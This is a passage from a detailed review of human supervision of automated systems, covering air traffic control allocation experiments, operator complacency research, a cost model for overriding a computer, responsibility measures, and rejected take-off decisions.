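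The complaint and the reliability figures are compatible. A solution can keep two aircraft safely apart and still send one of them on a needlessly long detour. Controllers in a later experiment criticised SAINTEX for this, saying that it wasted fuel and time. A controller who could have saved an airline some fuel had a reasonable objection even if the computer's solution was safe. If most objections were of this kind, a right to take conflicts back would have improved efficiency more than safety, and the time spent using it could even have reduced safety.

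The experiment cannot settle this, because the two modes also differed in who allocated the conflicts. A mode in which the computer allocated them and the radar controller could take one back would have shown the effect of the right to object. The group's next platform came close to such a mode, but gave someone else the right to object.

### SPECTRA V2: the planning controller gets a veto

SPECTRA V2 had workstations for both the radar controller and the planning controller, and a new program called PLAF, from the French for "allocation planning". PLAF predicted the traffic and the radar controller's tasks about half an hour ahead. For each task, it gave the earliest start time, the deadline, the expected duration and whether SAINTEX could do it.

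PLAF then looked for groups of tasks that one person could not complete without doing two at once. Suppose two conflicts each take four minutes of the radar controller's time, and both need solving between 10:00 and 10:07. The controller cannot do eight minutes of work in seven, so PLAF gives one of the conflicts to SAINTEX if at least one is shareable. If neither is, the overload remains and PLAF can only show it on the screen. This method avoids the problem with the earlier implicit mode because the computer considers future conflicts before it allocates the present ones. It is also simpler than the process-plant optimiser because it only has to find a workable split.

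The experiment compared three conditions:

- In the control condition, the two controllers had no help from SAINTEX or PLAF.
- In explicit mode, the controllers allocated conflicts themselves. This was usually the planning controller's job.
- In assisted explicit mode, PLAF allocated each conflict, and only the planning controller could change its decision, by giving the conflict to the radar controller.

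SAINTEX waited until the calculated time to send its order to the aircraft, so the planning controller could often veto the order by changing the allocation first. The radar controller had no right to change the allocation and could only try to persuade the planning controller to do so.

Three pairs of qualified controllers took part over three weeks at a control centre in eastern France, and the partners swapped roles during the trials. To correct the flaw in the earlier design, the researchers ran each condition first for one pair, second for another and third for the remaining one, and combined each condition once with each of the three traffic scenarios. The traffic was based on recordings of real flights, packed to about 60 aircraft an hour.

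Recordings of what the controllers said while they worked favoured the assisted mode. The more help the computer gave, the further ahead the controllers planned and the more easily they cooperated with each other. Debernard, Guiost and colleagues (2009) likewise conclude in *Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems* that the aids seemed to make the controllers' work better planned and less driven by events.

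But it is unclear how much of this benefit came from letting the computer allocate conflicts. The assisted mode also gave the controllers a third screen, which showed predicted conflicts and periods of overload. In explicit mode they saw only the detected conflicts and SAINTEX's proposals. People who can see half an hour of predicted traffic will probably plan further ahead, whoever allocates them. Two of the three planning controllers used the screen to find conflicts and follow the growth of traffic, but only one in three radar controllers took the time to look at it.

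The simulation also made the controllers' ordinary work harder. In a real control room, they find conflicts by arranging paper strips, one for each flight, and checking whether two aircraft will pass over the same beacon at the same time. The researchers used straight routes because SAINTEX required them, so each route had at most two beacons and this method no longer worked. This put the unaided controllers at a disadvantage.

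Radar controllers accepted the new arrangement, although they still could not change an allocation. They said they preferred the planning controller to allocate conflicts, because that person has more information, gets it earlier and may have more time. They generally respected their colleague's decisions and left the conflicts to SAINTEX. In the earlier experiment, radar controllers had objected to an allocation they could not revise, so the lack of a personal veto was probably only part of the problem. They seem to have been willing to do without a veto if a colleague they trusted had one.

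Their acceptance also had limits. The controllers thought SAINTEX would be useless in the traffic of the time, because there were so few conflicts that handing some over would leave them with too little to do. SAINTEX also took no account of the weather, military zones, aircraft breakdowns or the behaviour of pilots. Debernard and colleagues report that controllers had limited trust in SAINTEX and wanted to be able to take back conflicts they had given it.

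### Did the controllers keep checking?

Radar controllers handed about a third of the sector's traffic to SAINTEX, but told the researchers that they kept checking its actions, just as they always check automatic systems in their normal work. If their account is accurate, handing over the traffic saved them less work than it might seem, because checking a conflict still takes time.

The recordings show that the more responsible controllers felt for the allocation, the more they criticised what the machine did. A mode where the computer allocates the conflicts and the human may merely change the allocation therefore seems likely to produce less criticism. This suggests complacency, the tendency to accept a machine's work without checking it enough. In some cases the veto may have been mostly nominal, because a planning controller who doesn't examine an allocation has no reason to block it.

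The two findings do not strictly contradict each other. A radar controller can look at every aircraft that SAINTEX turns without ever asking whether SAINTEX should have been given the conflict. People tend to describe their work as more careful than it is, especially to researchers studying it. But less criticism could also mean that PLAF allocated conflicts well.

The published results of the SPECTRA experiments do not include how many wrong decisions the computer made or how many of those the controllers contested, so they do not show whether the controllers' trust in the computer was complacent or well founded.

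### A third aircraft changes the task

Many of the disagreements with SAINTEX began before it calculated anything, when it divided the traffic into problems. Hoc and Debernard concluded that it did this poorly and that its division interfered with the controllers' own picture of the situation. Guiost, Debernard and colleagues also report in *Towards a Multi-sector cooperation in Air-Traffic Control supported by a Meta-Common Workspace* that SPECTRA V2 sometimes hampered controllers because its strategies were at odds with theirs.

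An invented example shows how this can happen. Aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B is flying north at the same speed and level, and they will reach the same point at the same moment. Aircraft C is flying east alongside A, 12 nautical miles to the south. Aircraft must stay at least 6 nautical miles apart. C never comes within 8 nautical miles of A or B, so a program that compares the aircraft in pairs finds one conflict, between A and B, and labels it shareable.

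The program selects a right turn for A, so that A passes behind B. If A flies parallel to its original route but *d* miles further south, the smallest distance between A and B is *d*/√2. To keep them 6 miles apart, *d* has to be about 8.5 miles. But this puts A only 3.5 miles from C, which creates a new conflict.

A controller looking at the same screen sees a problem with three aircraft. Turning A left instead would take it in front of B and further from C. The controller might also have other plans for C that the program has no record of. To this controller, "A and B" is not a sensible task to assign, because whoever solves it needs to know what will happen to C.

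SAINTEX was meant to take only conflicts with no other aircraft in the way, so a careful enough check would have excluded this one. But the check would have had to match the controller's view of which aircraft were in the way, and Debernard and colleagues note that a controller may treat another aircraft as part of a conflict because of strategy or workload.

If the allocator assigns A and B to the computer and leaves C with the radar controller, the two have to coordinate every move. A planning controller with a veto would sensibly use it and give the whole problem to the radar controller. The planning controller would be rejecting the division of the work, so calculating A's turn faster or more accurately would not prevent the veto. The planning controllers in the V2 experiment gave a conflict to SAINTEX only if its solution worked, caused no further conflicts and came when the radar controller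 was overloaded. The solution in this example does not meet the condition of causing no further conflicts.

The planning controller also can't adjust SAINTEX's solution, only veto it. A controller who just wants aircraft A to turn left instead of right has to take the whole conflict away from SAINTEX. Controllers asked to be able to change the time of an order or the strategy for solving a conflict. Refusals in such a system may therefore overstate how much the human disagrees with the computer.

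Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, gives a similar explanation for controllers' reluctance to accept automation in general. Operators may reject a system because its reasoning is hidden, but also because it differs from theirs. The research project behind this work started from the hypothesis that controllers would more readily accept advice that matched their own style of solving conflicts. This approach is risky because a computer that solves problems as its operator does may make the same mistakes, and the operator will be less likely to notice them.

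### AMANDA: the controller defines the task

The group responded by delegating functions to the computer instead of whole tasks. In task allocation, a computer that receives a conflict does everything from finding it to sending the orders. In function delegation, a human decides what the problem is and how to approach it, then gives the computer particular functions, such as calculating a path or sending an order at the right time. The group built this idea into a project called AMANDA ("Automation and MAN-machine Delegation of Action").

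Before designing the tool, Debernard and colleagues studied how controllers work with each other. In one experiment, seven pairs managed simulated traffic, and the researchers periodically stopped the simulation to ask the radar controllers what they intended to do. In another, six teams each had one planning controller and two radar controllers. Each radar controller could give orders only to a fixed set of aircraft, so the two had to cooperate whenever a conflict involved aircraft from both sets.

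The researchers coded what the team members said to each other. Of the coded statements, 58% volunteered information and 15% requested it. When two controllers' views of the situation differed, one of them imposed a view in 58% of cases and accepted the other's in 19%. They negotiated in the remaining 23%, mainly about strategy. Debernard and colleagues explain that in heavy traffic, imposing or accepting a view takes less effort than negotiating.

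Timing also mattered. In one team that shared information early, the controllers rarely disagreed later. Another team said little until the conflicts were closer, and then had to sort out its disagreements in the last minutes, when safety was at stake. Objections are easier to deal with while there is time to discuss them, which is another reason for controllers to agree on how to define a problem before a computer starts to work on it.

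These results suggested that the controllers should keep control of strategy, because it is what they most need to argue about and a computer is bad at arguing. Two controllers can persuade each other with a brief explanation, while a program needs explicit instructions that it can calculate with. The group therefore gave AMANDA V2 a solver, STAR, that does not choose strategies, and a shared screen, the common work space, where the controllers and STAR enter problems, strategies and solutions.

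In the three-aircraft example, the controllers would put A, B and C into a "cluster". They would then enter a directive, such as "turn A in front of B", which sets the strategy but not the exact angle or time. STAR would calculate a range of paths that follow the directive and choose one by weighing the controllers' preferences, the distance between aircraft, the number of orders and the size of the detour. The result might be an order to turn A 30 degrees left at 10:05. The radar controller could carry out the order or delegate it to STAR.

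Suppose instead that the controllers overlook C. They create a cluster with only A and B and enter "turn A behind B". STAR calculates the path, finds that it brings A too close to C, and adds C to the cluster. The controllers can then change the directive, add a restriction or tell STAR to ignore C because they will deal with it themselves. STAR checks again for new conflicts before it sends any order. So the computer can still correct the controllers' view of the problem, but the controllers make the final decision. They can also change only the part of a solution they dislike, whereas with SAINTEX they could only take back the whole conflict.

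### Who should do the defining?

Six professional controllers, in three pairs, tested AMANDA V2 for two days each. The 45-minute scenarios had 36 to 42 aircraft, twice the usual number. In situation A, the pair had the common work space but STAR was off. In situation B, the planning controller created the clusters and chose the strategies, and the radar controller decided whether to accept, change or refuse STAR's solutions. In situation C, the planning controller only created the clusters, and the radar controller chose the strategies and delegated the work. The researchers varied the order of the situations and which traffic scenario went with each, as they had for SPECTRA V2.

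The radar controller was busier in situation C than in situation A, so the tool made more work for the person it was supposed to help. Workload ratings were also significantly higher in C than in A. In situation B, the radar controller gave fewer orders to aircraft but spent more time on the common work space, and was about as busy as without STAR. The planning controller took on the extra work of defining the problems. Debernard and colleagues considered B the best division of the work.

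Controllers created at least one cluster for 93% of conflicts. In the two situations with STAR, they entered a strategy or a delayed order for 75% of the clusters. They delegated 63% of those to STAR, but only 24% of the delegated clusters from start to finish. So they delegated about 47% of all clusters in these situations at least in part, and about 11% completely. Partial delegation was more common in C, but complete delegation was more common in B.

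In most cases of partial delegation, STAR ordered the turn and the radar controller then sent the aircraft back to its route. STAR used a minimum distance of 12 nautical miles, twice the standard, and would have waited longer before sending the aircraft back. For two aircraft crossing at right angles, as A and B do in the example, 12 miles of separation requires a sideways detour of about 17 miles, compared with 8.5 for the standard 6. The controllers could see that the danger had passed and ended the detour early. Debernard and colleagues take this as evidence that the controllers were monitoring the conflicts properly.

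STAR's orders were safe, so these interventions reflect the controllers' preference for a smaller safety margin rather than errors by the program. The cautious margin also helps to explain why fuel consumption was lowest with STAR off in 66% of cases, although the difference was only 1 to 2%. Reducing the margin could prevent many of the interventions, but it would also remove some protection against errors in the predicted paths.

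According to Guiost and colleagues, the conflict alert, an alarm that sounds when aircraft are about to come too close, never went off during the experiment, even with twice the normal traffic. This is a good result for the controllers, but it does not show that delegation made them safer, because by that account the alarm was also silent when STAR was off. All three situations included the common work space, so the experiment cannot show how much that screen contributed. With only three pairs, most of the results could not be tested statistically, and Debernard and colleagues called for a larger trial. The controllers also found the interface awkward and wanted to enter strategies with fewer steps.

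The evaluation does not report how often controllers refused STAR's solutions, or compare STAR directly with SAINTEX, so the claim that function delegation prevents refusals rests mainly on reasoning. That reasoning is persuasive for cases like the three-aircraft example, in which the human objects to the task itself. It is less persuasive when the problem is not in dispute but the computer calculates a poor solution, because someone still has to notice that the solution is poor.

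Function delegation also brings back the extra work that implicit allocation was meant to remove. Somebody has to define each problem, choose a strategy and judge the result, which takes time when traffic is heaviest. Both SPECTRA V2 and AMANDA V2 worked best when the planning controller did much of this work. An operator who runs a plant alone has no such colleague, and would be in much the same position as the radar controller in situation C.

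## Laboratory operators and a computer that sometimes fails

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides when the computer fails, and so can count how many of its mistakes people catch. The published SPECTRA results do not include this count. The hit rate is the share of the computer's wrong commands that the human contests, and the false-contest rate is the share of its right commands that the human contests.

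### When a right to override is worth having

Suppose a computer sends commands to a plant and an operator can replace any of them immediately, so that every contest is an override. Let *q* be the chance that a command is wrong, *h* the hit rate, *f* the false-contest rate, and *s* the chance that the operator's own command corrects a wrong one. *L*w is the loss from leaving a wrong command in place, and *L*r is the loss from replacing a right one.

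The operator prevents a loss if the command is wrong, the operator contests it and the replacement works. On average this saves *q·h·s·L*w per command. The operator causes a loss by contesting a right command, which costs (1 − *q*)*·f·L*r on average. The right to override is therefore worth having when

*q·h·s·L*w > (1 − *q*)*·f·L*r

Suppose a hypothetical operator contests 60% of wrong commands and 2% of right ones, and 90% of the operator's replacements work. If leaving a wrong command in place and spoiling a right one cause equal losses, overrides break even when *q*, the share of commands that are wrong, is 0.02 / (0.54 + 0.02), or about 3.6%. Out of 1,000 commands from a computer that is wrong 5% of the time, the operator repairs 27 and spoils 19. If the computer is wrong only 2% of the time, the operator repairs 11 and spoils 20, and the plant would do better without the overrides.

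If a wrong command does ten times as much harm as a needless override, the threshold falls to about 0.37%. At that point only one override in ten corrects a real mistake, so a manager who reviewed the overrides might want to abolish the right to override, even though its benefits equal its harms.

Right commands greatly outnumber wrong ones, so the false-contest rate *f* has a large effect. With equal losses, halving *f* to 1% lowers the threshold to 1.8%, while raising *h* from 60% to 90% lowers it to 2.4%. But halving *f* does more good only if the computer is wrong less than about 3.6% of the time. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the same increase in *h* repairs 13.5 more commands per 1,000, while halving *f* spares 9.5.

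The inequality leaves out the attention operators need to watch the commands. At an error rate of 5% and equal losses, the overrides prevent a net 8 losses per 1,000 commands. If watching those 1,000 commands distracts operators enough to cause 8 equally harmful mistakes elsewhere, the benefit disappears. The inequality also assumes that a failed replacement does no more damage than the original command.

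### Choosing a human, a computer or both

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a criterion for the closely related choice of whether a human or a machine should detect failures. The designer needs to know each candidate's probabilities of misses and false alarms, the benefit or harm from each right or wrong decision, and how common failures are. The designer then weights each outcome by its probability and gives the job to the candidate with the better expected value.

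The override inequality applies the same reasoning to detecting the computer's own wrong commands, which can change the answer. Suppose the computer gets 50 commands in 1,000 wrong and the operator, working alone, would get 80 wrong. If only one of them can do the job, it should be the computer. But if the operator from the example checks the computer's commands, 42 turn out badly, fewer than with either alone.

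This works only if the operator catches the computer's mistakes. If both rely on the same faulty gauge, the hit rate might be 10%, and the operator would repair about 4 commands and still spoil 19. A designer can't infer the hit rate from the operator's error rate when working alone, and has to measure it on the computer's actual mistakes. Sheridan and Parasuraman's method can also compare modes of automation, so a designer could use it to compare "computer alone" with "computer with override".

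### Why the hit rate is not fixed

An operator can change both *h* and *f* by becoming more or less willing to intervene, so values measured once may not be valid in the inequality for every future version of the computer.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing how people tell real signals from noise, describes this trade-off. It treats the evidence against a command as a number that tends to be higher when the command is wrong. The operator contests a command if the number exceeds some limit. A lower limit catches more wrong commands but also rejects more right ones. In the simplest version, both kinds of evidence follow bell curves of equal width, and the distance between their peaks, *d′*, measures how well the operator can tell them apart. A hit rate of 60% and a false-contest rate of 2% imply a *d′* of about 2.3. The same operator could also produce the other rates in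 this table:

| False-contest rate | Hit rate | Computer error rate above which overrides pay, with equal losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 39% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 60% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 75% | 6.9% |

A sensible operator should become more reluctant to intervene as the computer improves. If the computer is wrong 1% of the time, and contesting a right command does as much harm as accepting a wrong one, this operator does best by contesting only about 0.07% of right commands, and so catching only 19% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 commands, the operator then repairs 17 and spoils 7. An operator who misses most of the computer's errors is therefore not always careless.

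But the hit rate may also fall because people stop looking. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic literature review, describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively. An operator who stops looking becomes less able to tell right commands from wrong ones, and a change in willingness to intervene will not restore that ability.

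### Constant and varying reliability

The best-known experiments on this problem come from Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, reports two experiments. In one, 24 adults used a simple flight simulation with three tasks. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and maintained fuel levels by switching pumps on and off. A computer did most of the third task, which was to watch four meters for malfunctions.

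Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. When the computer detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the fault on the meter and press a key. The simulation corrected any fault that remained after ten seconds. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks, but also told them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

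For one group, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for half of this group and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For the second group, reliability alternated between these levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed twelve blocks, and in the last two the computer detected no malfunctions.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in each of the eleven later blocks, people whose computer varied in reliability caught significantly more of its misses. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's stayed low. When the computer stopped working altogether, that group improved but never caught up.

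A rational reluctance to intervene does not explain this result. The less reliable constant computer missed 7 malfunctions per block, while the varying computer missed an average of 4.5. People using the constant computer therefore had more reason to watch the meters, yet they caught a smaller share of the malfunctions it missed. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute this to complacency. They suggest that people form a fixed opinion of a machine when they first use it, and that consistent behaviour reinforces this opinion even when the machine performs poorly.

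They found no significant difference between the two constant levels. This is only weak evidence against the idea that higher reliability lowers the hit rate, because each level had just six participants if the groups were equal in size. The computer also missed at least two malfunctions every ten minutes, whereas a real controller might work for months without failing.

The comparison still shows that a fall in the operator's hit rate can cancel the benefit of a better computer. Suppose an operator catches 80% of the malfunctions missed by the computer that detects 56.25% of them. Together they detect 91.25%. If the operator's hit rate fell to 30% after a switch to the 87.5% computer, the total would still be 91.25%.

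*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 participants in all. When participants had other tasks to do as well, after about 20 minutes they were substantially worse at detecting the computer's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When they had only the meters to watch, they caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but participants missed them when other tasks competed for their attention, as they usually do for an operator who controls some variables and supervises others.

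The experiments are less informative about false contests, because participants could not replace the computer's correct responses. Their keys stopped working while it corrected a fault. They were catching the computer's omissions, which is only part of a global supervisor's job.

### Giving the task back from time to time

To counter complacency, a designer could have the computer occasionally hand the task back to the operator. Making the computer less consistent is a worse option, because an operator will not trust a computer that fails on purpose. The other experiment in the 1992 report tested such handovers, but not whether they prevent complacency.

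Another 24 young adults did the same three tasks by hand for ten minutes, with one task automated for the next ten, and then by hand again. They repeated this cycle four times. Automating one task helped people with some of the others. For example, people watched the meters more accurately when the computer did the tracking, although the benefit faded with practice. Returning to manual control caused no significant loss of performance.

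The automated tasks also contained small deviations, and the experimenters asked participants to report any they had noticed. Participants reported 50% of those in tracking, 40% in monitoring and 25% in fuel management. They may have noticed more than they reported, because they had to remember the deviations until later and could not correct them. Fuel management was the most complex of the three tasks, which makes it a good candidate for an allocator to take from a busy operator, but these figures suggest the operator would be least likely to notice the computer's mistakes there.

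### Noticing that a computer has become worse

A computer can also lose reliability gradually. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses data that Tan and colleagues published in 2026. Sixty participants used a decision aid that started with a reliability of 75% or 90%. Its reliability then fell by 5% or 10%, or stayed the same, and nobody told them which. The analysis measured how likely participants were to have reported a failure after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 trials.

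People were more likely to report larger losses, and more likely to report a failure the longer they watched. They reported small losses less often when the aid had started at 90% than when it had started at 75%. This is surprising if the losses are percentage points. A 5-point drop raises the number of errors per 100 trials by half for the better aid, from 10 to 15, but only by a fifth for the worse one, from 25 to 30. The larger proportional increase should be easier to notice.

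One possible explanation is that people give a good aid the benefit of the doubt. They may also have made fewer false reports about it because the aid sometimes had no loss to report. In either case, an operator who judges the computer only by its visible errors needs many trials to detect a small decline, and in a plant the decline might matter before the operator has seen that many.

In the experiments of *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants classified shapes with the help of automated cues. When the shapes were difficult, participants were more likely to seek help and were more influenced by that help. They processed information more efficiently with valid cues than with invalid ones. Relying on help is reasonable when one's own judgement is weak, but it also means that people are least likely to contest a wrong answer when the problem is hard.

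Better information might raise the hit rate. In *Embodied Supervision* by Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024), ten participants tried to identify which of three moving targets an operator was following. A person played the part of the automation. Participants chose correctly 88% of the time when they could feel the operator's joystick movements through their own joystick, 85% when they could only see them, and 87% when they could do neither. Only the difference between feeling and seeing was statistically significant, so it is unclear whether feeling the movements is better than having no access to them. The visual result gives designers a reason for caution, since an extra display can distract a supervisor instead of helping.

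### Supervising a computer that does the job better

A more basic objection to expecting a high hit rate is that employers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" in 1983.

Her argument starts with decisions that follow fully specified rules. A computer can make these faster than a person, using more factors and more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following the rules. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the employer chose the computer because human judgement was inadequate for these decisions, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree.

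An operator could check each decision in detail only if the computer used methods and worked at a speed that a person can follow. Bainbridge notes that this may be technically less efficient. The employer would give up some of the computer's advantage to make supervision possible.

She adds that people, however motivated, cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

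Long periods of monitoring can also lower *s*, the chance that a replacement command works. Manual skills deteriorate without practice, so operators who take over may make a process swing back and forth around its target. They also need up-to-date knowledge of the process. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly takes over from a computer has had no such preparation. If *s* falls from 90% to 45% in the invented example, the threshold for equal losses rises from 3.6% to 6.9%.

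Her remedies include letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift and giving them practice on a simulator. She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously, because an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

Bainbridge's argument is very strong if the human and the computer use the same information for the same calculation. It is weaker if the operator knows something that the computer doesn't, as with the drifting gauge in the six-loop plant. The computer may be better on average and still be wrong in cases that a person can recognise. A right to override is most useful in these cases, and a designer can help operators recognise more of them by providing sources of information that do not pass through the computer.

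### Trust and the reluctance to hand over work

Operators also contest computers for reasons unrelated to a particular mistake. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They argue that trust influences how much people rely on machines, just as it influences how much they rely on each other.

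Too much trust in the computer lowers the hit rate, and too little raises the false-contest rate. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She connects this with how much skill matters to the people who have it. If the automation was working properly, switching to manual was a false contest, although it may have helped the operators stay in practice.

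Lehman (2019) studied when people hand tasks to automation. Greater reliability increased trust, but participants tended to keep control even when the automation was highly reliable and keeping control made them run out of time. In a plant with implicit allocation, such people might take back tasks they have no time to do. Under the inequality, these would be false contests, and they would do the most harm when the operator was already overloaded.

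### Orders and suggestions

In *Studies of dynamic task allocation in an aerial search environment*, Morris, Rouse and Ward (1988) tested whether the person or the computer should allocate the work. Participants had to identify visual targets while doing a continuous tracking task. They worked without help, with a computer aid they could give the identification task to, or with an aid that took over the task when a model of human performance indicated that it should.

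Participants performed better overall with an aid, and better with automatic than with manual allocation, but they preferred manual allocation. The SPECTRA experiments later produced much the same result with air traffic controllers. Morris and colleagues also found that people did better at unaided work when an aid was available, but only if they controlled the allocation. They may have worked more calmly or planned better because they knew they could get help. The override inequality does not include this benefit of controlling the allocation.

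These experiments compared allocation by the human with allocation by the computer. A designer who chooses the computer must still decide how binding its decisions are. The computer can issue an order, which takes effect unless the human stops it, or a suggestion, which takes effect only if the human accepts it.

Whether the computer's allocations are orders or suggestions matters most when the operator is too busy to respond. Suppose a computer makes 1,000 allocations, of which 50 are wrong, and the operator has no time to consider 200 of them. If mistakes are as common among these 200 as among the rest, 190 are right and 10 are wrong. If the allocations are orders, all 200 take effect, including the 10 wrong ones, whereas if they are suggestions, all 200 lapse, including the 190 right ones. Suggestions are better for these 200 only if a wrong allocation does more than 19 times as much harm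 as losing a right one.

Suggestions also take time to answer, even when they are right. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer too. But a suggestion requires a response, while an operator can let an order pass without reading it. If requiring a response raises the hit rate enough, suggestions could be better whenever the operator has time to consider them, but they are a poor choice for decisions that must be made in seconds.

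A fair experiment would use the same computer, with the same mistakes, for both forms. It would need to measure hits, false contests and unanswered suggestions separately, because a gain in one and a loss in another could cancel out in a single performance score.

### How much does a supervisor contribute?

Counting overrides is also a way to measure how much influence a supervisor has. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a measure of causal responsibility, meaning a person's actual contribution to what happens. They distinguish it from role responsibility, the duties the person is accountable for.

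ResQu uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. If *Y* is the computer's decision and *Z* is the action finally taken, the human's share is

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

The denominator is the uncertainty about the action before anyone knows the computer's decision, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the human always follows the computer, knowing its decision removes all the uncertainty, so the human's share is 0. If the action is unrelated to the computer's decision, the share is 1.

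Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. A human always makes the final decision, combining the computer's classification with independent information. They assume that this person is perfectly rational and knows how good the computer is. In their numerical example, the human's share drops below 20% when the computer is more than twice as sensitive as the human, measured by *d′*, and is close to zero when the computer is more than three times as sensitive.

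The share rises again if the human and the computer's designers value outcomes very differently, because a rational person relies less on good advice that serves someone else's goals. With a computer three times as sensitive, the share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% when the human's and the designers' thresholds for action differ more than tenfold.

The model gives the same result whether the human has to authorise an attack or only has the chance to stop it, because it leaves out time. An operator who is too busy to answer has very different effects in the two arrangements, as the example of orders and suggestions showed.

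If a computer issues two opposite commands equally often and a supervisor reverses 5% of each kind, the ResQu share is 29%. At 1% it is 8%, and at 0.1% it is about 1%. The share is larger than the proportion of reversed commands because rare reversals are hard to predict. However, a supervisor who reversed 5% of the commands at random would also score 29%, so the share measures the supervisor's influence but not whether that influence is good.

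Suppose this computer is wrong 0.5% of the time and its supervisor is the operator from the first example. Out of 1,000 commands, the operator reverses 3 wrong ones and 20 right ones, for a ResQu share of about 16%. If the operator stopped contesting right commands and still caught the same 3 mistakes, the share would fall to 3%, even though the operator would be doing the job better. Douer and Meyer prove that greater human sensitivity increases the share. But their proof assumes that the human also adjusts the threshold for action to the best value, whereas this operator catches no more mistakes than before.

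Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be misleading, because a person with important functions may still have little effect on outcomes. This is convincing as a warning about blame, but a supervisor who corrects only 3 commands in 1,000 may still be very valuable if each correction prevents an explosion.

The model also describes ideal behaviour, and real people may rely on a computer more or less than they should. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, ask whether the model describes how people actually behave. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) reports that the model can predict both people's actual responsibility and how responsible they feel. If so, supervisors of very good computers may come to feel that little depends on them, and may watch less closely as a result.

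An average share of responsibility is of limited use for investigating a particular accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore introduces separate measures for past events, two of which concern a single interaction. An older model, which Douer and Meyer describe in their first paper, shows how a judgement about one event can differ from the average. It assigns an agent a responsibility of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes, mainly to other agents' actions, that would have made this agent's action decisive.

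If a tank overflows and the operator could have prevented it by closing a valve, *N* is 0 and the operator's responsibility is 1. If a colleague also had to stop a pump and did not, *N* is 1 and the operator's responsibility is one half. Either figure could apply to an operator whose average share is 3%. But the formula leaves out what the operator knew, so an inquiry would still have to find out whether anyone had told them the tank was nearly full.

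## Take-off with a failed engine: who decides to stop

An airline crew that gets an engine alarm during take-off may have only a second or two to decide whether to stop. The right choice depends on whether the aircraft has reached a speed called V1, which varies with its weight, the runway and the weather. US regulations, quoted in Code7700's *Abort Authority*, define V1 in two ways. It is the highest speed at which the pilot can take the first stopping action, such as braking, and still stop within the distance allowed. It is also the lowest speed at which a pilot who has just lost an engine can continue and still reach the required height. The crew should therefore stop if the aircraft is below V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing.

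Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, has analysed this decision in detail. In *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), he writes that pilots have a second or two to notice the alarm, work out what is happening, judge whether it justifies stopping, and pull back the throttles.

BCA's *Rejected Takeoff Authority* (2019), an article for business-jet pilots, gives an example with a top speed of 130 knots, in which starting to stop two seconds after V1 adds 500 feet to the distance. The manufacturer Gulfstream allows 1 to 1.25 seconds for the crew to react before V1, so a crew that starts thinking about an alarm at V1 is already too late to stop safely.

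Pilots can easily lose a second trying to understand the problem. In Flying's *Rejected Takeoffs Reconsidered*, an airline pilot describes hesitating like this during a rejected take-off at low speed. Near V1, the same delay could take an aircraft off the end of the runway.

*Rejected Takeoff Authority* cites a 2010 study by the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, which found that the rate of accidents and serious incidents in high-speed rejected take-offs was 24% lower after a 1993 industry study of the problem than before it, but still too high. According to OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren’t new*, one study found that almost half of all high-speed rejections were the wrong decision. That figure leaves out every take-off that a crew rightly continued, so it doesn't mean that pilots are wrong half the time, but it makes it reasonable to ask whether a computer would decide better.

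### Comparing the pilot with the computer

Inagaki published a probability model of rejected take-offs in 2000. It starts when an engine alarm goes off and compares the expected loss if the pilot decides whether to stop with the expected loss if the computer decides. In the model, the alarm may be false, and the pilot may misread the situation or hesitate to judge whether the alarm is true. The loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances.

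The formulas and numbers below are a simplified illustration of this reasoning and are not Inagaki's own.

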